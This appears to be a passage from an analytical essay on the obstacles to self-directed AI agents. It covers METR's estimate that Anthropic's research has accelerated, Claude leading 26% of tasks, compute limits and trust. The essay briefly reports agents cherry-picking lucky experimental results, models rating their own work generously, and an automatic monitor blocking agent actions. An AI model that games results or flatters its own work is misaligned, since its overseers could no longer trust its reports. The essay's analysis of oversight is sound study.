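At t = 0.2, agents' judgement would keep improving but fall further behind their other abilities. Nobody has measured t, and outsiders can't easily do so. Models have improved at METR's judgement tasks, and The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Claude's score at choosing the next step in difficult research sessions rose from 51% to 64% in five months. But AI companies also train models on people's ratings and corrections, so these gains may not have come from checkable work at all. An experiment could train two copies of a model, give only one of them more checkable tasks, and compare their judgement. The explanation would gain support if the extra tasks didn't improve that copy's judgement, and would be refuted if they improved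 it as much as they improved its checkable work.

Patel replies that agents may not need the transfer. Mathematicians value most open questions for the theories that answering them might inspire, so a solution alone lacks much of that value. AI companies mainly want a method that trains a better model, whether or not anyone understands why it works. A system that can only solve well-posed problems would therefore be more useful to AI companies than to mathematicians. In autumn 2026, AI took 88 hours to solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of the most famous in mathematics, but it did not have to come up with the question.

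In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) discusses an objection from a reader, Cindy Wu. Wu argues that researchers must define a metric before they can optimize for it, and that most of the work is finding one a model can't game. Patel lists several candidates: pre-training loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen; how quickly a system masters an unfamiliar video game; and whether a system trained only on pre-1700 text could work out general relativity. Patel also argues that improvements to learning methods tend to apply widely. Researchers invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, for translation, and it later proved good at generating text and images.

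This answers Wu only in part. Pre-training loss is hard to fake, but a model with a lower loss may still choose the wrong project for a company. A clear score isn't enough either. Agents had one in Epoch AI's test of whether they could invent a training method, and they still reran almost identical jobs and picked out the lucky results.

### Agents don't learn on the job

A model's parameters normally stay fixed after training. An agent that works at a company for six months can keep notes, but the model reading them has not changed. In a June 2025 essay, *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*, Patel argued that this matters more than raw ability, because employees become valuable by building up context, examining their own failures and making small improvements. Patel compared relying on notes to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after the first mistake and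 giving the next one written instructions, which could never be good enough for a beginner to play well just from reading them.

Suppose a new employee needs 20 corrections in the first week and the number halves each week, while an agent needs five every week. After eight weeks, both have needed about 40 corrections, and from then on the employee needs almost none. An agent could therefore do better than a new hire in a one-week test and still be the worse choice for a long project.

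This assumes the agent stays the same. A new model might need three corrections a week instead of five, which would delay the crossover to 13 weeks, and a company that got a better model every two months might never reach it. But new models don't start out knowing that company's unwritten preferences, so the agent may keep making mistakes that depend on them. Notes should help with these, though the models in Epoch's board game experiment learned little from their own notes.

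In the 2025 essay, Patel gave even odds that by 2032 AI would learn on the job as easily as a person does, in any white-collar work. By November 2026, Patel's timelines were much shorter. Patel then expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months, and the best experts in every field by 2030.

In the reply to objections, Patel still argues that models are less productive because they learn poorly on the job, and observes that GPT-6 can solve a Millennium Prize problem but can't do a video editor's job. Patel now sees AI research as an exception, though, because so much of it can be checked. If AI can do that research without learning on the job, Patel expects it to make as much progress in a single year as there was between GPT-3 and GPT-6. The resulting systems could then learn as people do.

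The argument depends on the exception being right. AI research also involves learning from failed experiments and getting a sense of which small tests are misleading. Agents were particularly bad at this in the two research projects that Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues studied. A direct test of the explanation would be to leave one model at one company for three months and count how often it had to be corrected. If the number of corrections fell as fast as it does for a new employee, the explanation would be wrong.

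### Language models lack planning and goals

LeCun's objections go beyond the argument that errors compound. His 2022 paper *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* proposed a system with a world model, which predicts the results of possible actions, and a separate component that scores how undesirable those results would be. The system would search for the sequence of actions with the lowest predicted score before acting. A language model generates its next token without this built-in search. LeCun left Meta at the end of 2025 to found a company that builds systems based on world models.

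Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, raised a related objection on Patel's podcast in September 2025. He argued that predicting the next token isn't a real goal because it doesn't involve changing anything in the world, and that a system without a goal can't tell whether an action was right.

Agents' behaviour is the strongest evidence against both. Agents write plans, test them and drop the ones that fail, and it is hard to see how a system could solve a Millennium Prize problem without something that works like planning. A harness can also supply parts the model lacks, such as a separate planner or a way to simulate the result of an action. And reinforcement learning rewards models for results, which is closer to Sutton's idea of a goal than predicting text is.

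Having "goals of their own" can also mean either choosing a purpose or working out what to do to serve one. An engineer at a company does only the second, deciding what has to happen this week to serve the company's purpose. Self-direction needs that second ability. Agents have some of it, since they divide up large projects, but in Bottleneck Labs' business trial almost all the agents were idle most of the time once nobody told them what to do next.

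In January 2025, LeCun predicted that within five years nobody sensible would use language models as the central component of an AI system. He will have been wrong if the best engineering agents at the start of 2030 are still language models in a loop. The result may be less clear if companies gradually add world models to their existing systems.

### Impossible, out of reach for current methods, or slow?

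None of the five explanations implies that self-directed agents are impossible in principle. LeCun is trying to build a machine that plans, so the supposed limit applies only to language models. The closest thing to a limit in principle is that an agent can't look up a preference nobody has formed yet, but a human employee would also have to ask.

An inability to plan or to learn on the job would be a limit of current methods. If each extra nine of reliability is expensive, progress would be slow, and in Gorman's steeper version, full autonomy could remain too expensive for some work indefinitely. Weak transfer could be either kind of limit. If t is 0.2, current methods could produce good judgement slowly, but if there is no transfer at all (t = 0), people would need a new way to train it.

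Slow progress is easier for a company to plan around than a limit of current methods, because it can be extrapolated. If current methods have a limit, scores on checkable tasks could keep rising for years without producing a self-directed agent, until somebody invented what was missing, at a date nobody could predict. That difference gets smaller if AI also speeds up the search for new methods, which is why so much of the disagreement is about how fast AI research is going.

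### How much faster is Anthropic going?

The main obstacle is the one whose removal would make the most difference. Anthropic is a useful case because its research has sped up even though its agents are unreliable in the ways described so far.

A METR team equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, ending in late October 2026. The team reviewed internal data and interviewed about 15 employees, but did not try unreleased models itself. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had been between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3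 or 3.

The public part of the evidence is a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index that Anthropic uses internally. Scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, points out that this interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other ways of analysing the same benchmarks gave factors from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR thought most of them fitted about equally well. When METR included other developers' models, the factor fell to 1.4. This may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

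METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of it by October, though other factors probably mattered a lot in late 2025. On the central figures, AI alone would have raised the pace by a factor of about 1.7. Mowshowitz notes that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a smaller speedup this year, by a factor of 1.15 to 1.3.

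Outsiders can't check the part about causes. Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details about bottlenecks, because it could help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agreed with many of the conclusions but acknowledged that the redactions made them harder to check. The private version of Anthropic's August risk report gives some further support, with a central estimate of the speedup just below two. METR's separate *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold in July.

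If these estimates are roughly right, unreliability has not stopped agents from being extremely useful to people who supervise them. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments because each idea took a day or two to program, and now they try far more. In *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Chan and Huamani (2026) quote METR's finding that AI could not yet make "highly significant and fully autonomous contributions" to the most important parts of training, though staff did describe "signs of life". Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, as Lorica (2026) emphasises in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, so it may reveal little about how well agents would handle open-ended work.

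### What it means for Claude to lead a task

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, explains the method. Anthropic collected about 15,000 model-development tasks from July's work records, chat messages and other documents, and sorted them into 378 categories. Claude investigated how people and AI did each kind of work. A separate Claude evaluator then rated the work on Epoch AI's automation scale, from level 0 (no AI involvement) to level 5 (no human involvement).

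The 26% is the share of work at level 4, which Anthropic calls AI-led. None of the work was at level 5. More than 90% involved at least close collaboration with AI.

Mowshowitz quotes Benjamin Todd's extrapolation of Anthropic's figures, in which Claude leads Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and almost fully automates it by the end of that year. Two figures are very little to extrapolate from. A straight line through 1% in February and 26% in August reaches 100% in early 2028, while an S-shaped curve through the same points passes 90% by February 2027.

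The measure also assumes that a person is involved. Even if Claude led every task at Anthropic, people might still write every prompt and supervise all the work. The share at level 5, which was zero, is a better indicator of self-direction. Another weakness is that Claude helped produce the ratings, and models tend to rate their own work generously, although a constant bias would affect the measure's value at any one time more than its growth.

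### Would perfectly reliable agents run out of chips?

Even an agent that never made a mistake would have to wait for its experiments to finish. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) uses METR's result to estimate how much this waiting matters. Cotra works at METR but was not part of the team at Anthropic.

Progress in AI comes from bigger training runs and from better algorithms. If each supplied half of the old progress and only the algorithms sped up, they would now have to improve three times as fast to double the total. Cotra allows for a factor of two to three. Better algorithms in turn need both researchers' labour and chips for experiments. If the two matter equally, and the supply of chips grows as before, then

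speedup in algorithms = √(speedup in labour)

Labour would have to become four to nine times as productive. Cotra raises this to about ten, because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. In informal polls answered with emoji, Anthropic's staff said AI made them about 12 times as fast. METR treats these polls as very loose evidence, so their rough agreement with Cotra's figure means little.

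By this formula, agents that made labour 100 times as productive would speed up algorithmic progress only tenfold at first, and the productivity gain from perfect reliability would be reduced to its square root in the same way. The supply of chips, rather than unreliability, could then be the main obstacle to faster AI research. METR found no bottleneck at Anthropic that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but the details are redacted. In ordinary software engineering, where a test takes minutes on one machine, chips should matter much less.

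People's judgement might be a tighter limit than chips. Kwa, a METR researcher, offers some evidence against the most extreme version of this, in which extra code can't replace any other work (σ = 0 in the previous section's table). In that case, faster coding could at most double the amount of code, but Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024.

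Much of that code may be padding. Kwa estimates that AI might use 1.83 times as many lines for the same function, which would reduce the increase to 4.4-fold. If half of the remaining code was barely worth writing, the increase would be 2.2-fold, almost exactly what a strict bottleneck allows. Kwa thinks effects that large are unlikely, but others at METR disagree with the conclusion.

### Trust

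Companies also have to be willing to let an agent work unsupervised. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that new methods spread slowly because products, organisations and laws have to adapt to them. Where mistakes could do serious harm, they expect companies to hand over control only as systems prove reliable, and people to spend more and more of their work controlling AI. They think this will take decades. In their account, unreliability remains an obstacle that a better model doesn't remove at once.

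AI companies are a partial counterexample. IT之家 reports that Anthropic's agents made more than a billion decisions in August. An automatic monitor blocked about one in 47,000, or more than 20,000 in total. Other software flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week, and people reviewed the 50 or so with the highest priority. Anthropic already lets agents take an enormous number of actions that no person sees, though it has been much slower to let them decide the purpose of those actions.

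Outside these companies, it may be harder to show that an agent is reliable than to get one that is. Ruling out a 1% failure rate takes about 300 successes in a row. A company running ten week-long projects at a time would need 30 weeks to see that many, and would probably have replaced the model by then. The new model might be less dependable than the old one, as when Opus 4.8 sped up training less consistently than Opus 4.7 did.

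An agent could succeed on 300 projects and still do something harmful when it first gets access to the payment system, because the earlier projects never gave it the chance. Somebody also has to answer for the damage. A company can dismiss an employee who ignores a warning or take a contractor to court, but neither works on an agent, so the company may keep a person in charge of a project that the agent could have finished alone.
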